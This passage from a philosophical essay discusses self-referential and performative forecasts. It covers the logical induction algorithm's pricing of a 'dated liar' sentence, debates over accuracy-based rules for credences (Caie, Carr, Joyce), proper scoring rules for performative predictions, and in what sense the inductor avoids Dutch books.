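which is smallest at y = 0.8. The inductor cannot tell whether its price is just above or just below the threshold, so its estimate gives it no reason to prefer another number. The calculation treats the truth of χ_n as given and asks which number fits it best, whereas the steering forecaster chooses a number in order to change the truth of χ_n.

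### Should a belief be judged like an action?

The dispute over Caie's third step is partly about whether the rules for choosing actions also apply to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the practical example of a learner driver who will pass the test if and only if they practise. Passing is worth 10 with practice and 15 without, and failing is worth 2 with practice and 7 without. It would be a mistake to skip practice because doing so is worth more whether the driver passes or fails, since the real options are to practise and pass, worth 10, or not to practise and fail, worth 7. Greaves and Caie argue that the comparison of credences in Joyce's original argument makes the same mistake when credences influence the facts.

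According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce and Richard Pettigrew accept that incoherent credences can be the only rational ones in such cases. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein instead argue that beliefs and actions have different directions of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while an action is supposed to make the world fit the agent's aims, so different rules govern them.

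Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, tests the rule on a belief that makes itself true. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you will do it. If you are certain of success or failure, you will be exactly right, and any credence in between will be somewhat inaccurate. A rule that scores credences by their effects therefore requires you to be certain of either one. Greaves accepts this result. Carr objects that the teacher's information favours neither success nor failure, so a credence of one half must be permissible. It would also be strange for the same evidence to support both complete confidence and complete disbelief, but nothing in between.

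Joyce suggests that we can approve of the act of adopting a credence while criticizing the resulting state, much as it may be wise to take a pill that will make you choose badly later. Carr replies that this does not help with the handstand example, because certainty of success is a coherent state with nothing wrong in itself, and the only possible complaint is about how the agent became certain.

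Carr concludes that rational belief does not aim at accuracy in the sense that Caie's argument needs. The rules that protect coherence assess a credence even in worlds where nobody holds it. Carr admits that defenders of these rules therefore can't justify them by appealing to the goal of having accurate beliefs, and need another justification.

The price-setting algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is similar, because it checks each price for χ_n against both truth values, including the one that the price rules out. This is useful in a market because it keeps traders from gaining in either case. That justifies the inductor's prices as prices, whether or not they are accurate. Whether they are also the right credences depends on whether a belief should get credit for outcomes it has caused, and Carr's example is a good reason to think it should not.

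### Forecasts that influence their outcomes

Forecasters face this problem outside logic too. A published forecast of a bank run can lead people to withdraw their money, and researchers call such forecasts performative. A proper scoring rule, such as one based on squared error, gives an expert the best score, on average, for reporting her real probabilities. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, and that McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956.

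*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens without it. Let f(x) be the probability the expert assigns to the event after announcing the forecast x. An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(x) = x.

Suppose f(x) = 0.35 + 0.5x. The only honest forecast is 0.7, with an expected squared error of 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21. If the expert announces 1 instead, the probability of the event rises to 0.85 and her expected error falls to 0.15. This is the lowest error she can achieve, even though her forecast is higher than the probability she assigns to the event.

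Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has such cases, and they show that these cases are typical. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, in the ordinary setting, only honest reports maximize the expected score. For a broad class of randomly chosen functions f, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of earning the highest score. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the highest-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced.

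There may also be several honest forecasts to choose from. In their example of a bank run, if the expert forecasts 10, 60 or 90 percent, the probability of a run matches the forecast. The expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively, so the expert prefers forecasting 10 or 90 percent to forecasting 60, regardless of what the bank's customers would prefer.

When there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how steeply f can change, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the expert's error as small as they like. But the penalty for the same mistake must then vary enormously between probabilities, and no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

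The guarantee for two outcomes doesn't cover the dated liar. Its f is 1 below the threshold and 0 from the threshold on, so f has no limit on its steepness and no fixed point. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp from 1 down to 0, centred on 0.8, gives f a fixed point. The only honest forecast is then close to 0.8, with an expected error of about 0.16. The expert can still reduce the error to about 0.04 by announcing the number just below 0.8 where the ramp starts, because the event is certain there. So accuracy and honesty still conflict even if an honest forecast exists.

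Forecasting χ_n conditional on its price would be easy, because χ_n is certain to be true if the price is below 0.8 and certain to be false otherwise. But the market has to give a single price, and that price determines which condition holds.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider methods that remove the incentive to steer. The expert can choose the best forecast for a fixed set of probabilities, see how the forecast changes them, and repeat. A forecast that is still best for the probabilities it produces is a fixed point. They show that a prediction market's equilibrium is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight.

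Logical induction separates predicting from steering in a similar way. A trader earns the difference between a share's value and its price, and nothing for the accuracy of the market as a whole. Prices that always stayed just below 0.8 would have a low squared error, but traders could exploit them, so the logical induction criterion rules out the steering forecaster despite its better score. The criterion requires prices that efficient traders cannot exploit, regardless of how those prices affect the truth.

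### In what sense the inductor avoids a Dutch book

Even so, a bettor who can act on the exact prices always wins, by buying χ_n when its price is below the threshold and selling it otherwise. If a Dutch book is any betting strategy that is sure to win, the inductor can be Dutch booked.

Campbell-Moore argues that with sentences like π, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent whatever her credences are. One response is for the agent to minimize her guaranteed loss. For a one-share bet on χ_n, this again means a price just below 0.8, with a loss of about 20 cents. Campbell-Moore shows that one version of this rule is the same as Caie's accuracy rule with absolute errors. It therefore has the same unwelcome consequences, and it can conflict with the version that uses squared errors. In her thesis, Campbell-Moore recommends that an agent in this situation not bet according to her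 credences.

The traditional Dutch book argument concerns a fixed set of bets that loses in every possible world. Suppose χ_n costs 79 cents and its negation costs 21. No combination of bets on these two sentences at these prices loses both if χ_n is true and if it is false. The exact-price bettor buys χ_n, which would lose money if χ_n were false, and avoids a loss only because the price itself guarantees that χ_n is true. Carr describes Briggs's suggestion that a Dutch book reveals incoherence only if the bets lose in every possible world, including worlds where nobody makes them. By this test, the exact-price bettor's profit does not show that the inductor is incoherent.

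The test does not fully remove the problem. A bookmaker who profits from a theorem the market has not yet proved knows something the market doesn't. But the exact-price bettor only needs to read the market's own prices, so we can't blame the market's loss on a lack of computing power. The logical induction criterion protects the inductor only from efficient traders with continuous orders.

This protection is enough for the algorithm because its traders are part of a calculation and no money changes hands. An agent who used the inductor's prices as credences could reasonably be about 80 percent confident in a late dated liar. But she should decline to bet on it, because if she published those prices and offered to trade at them, she would lose at least 20 cents on every share to anyone who compared her price with the threshold.
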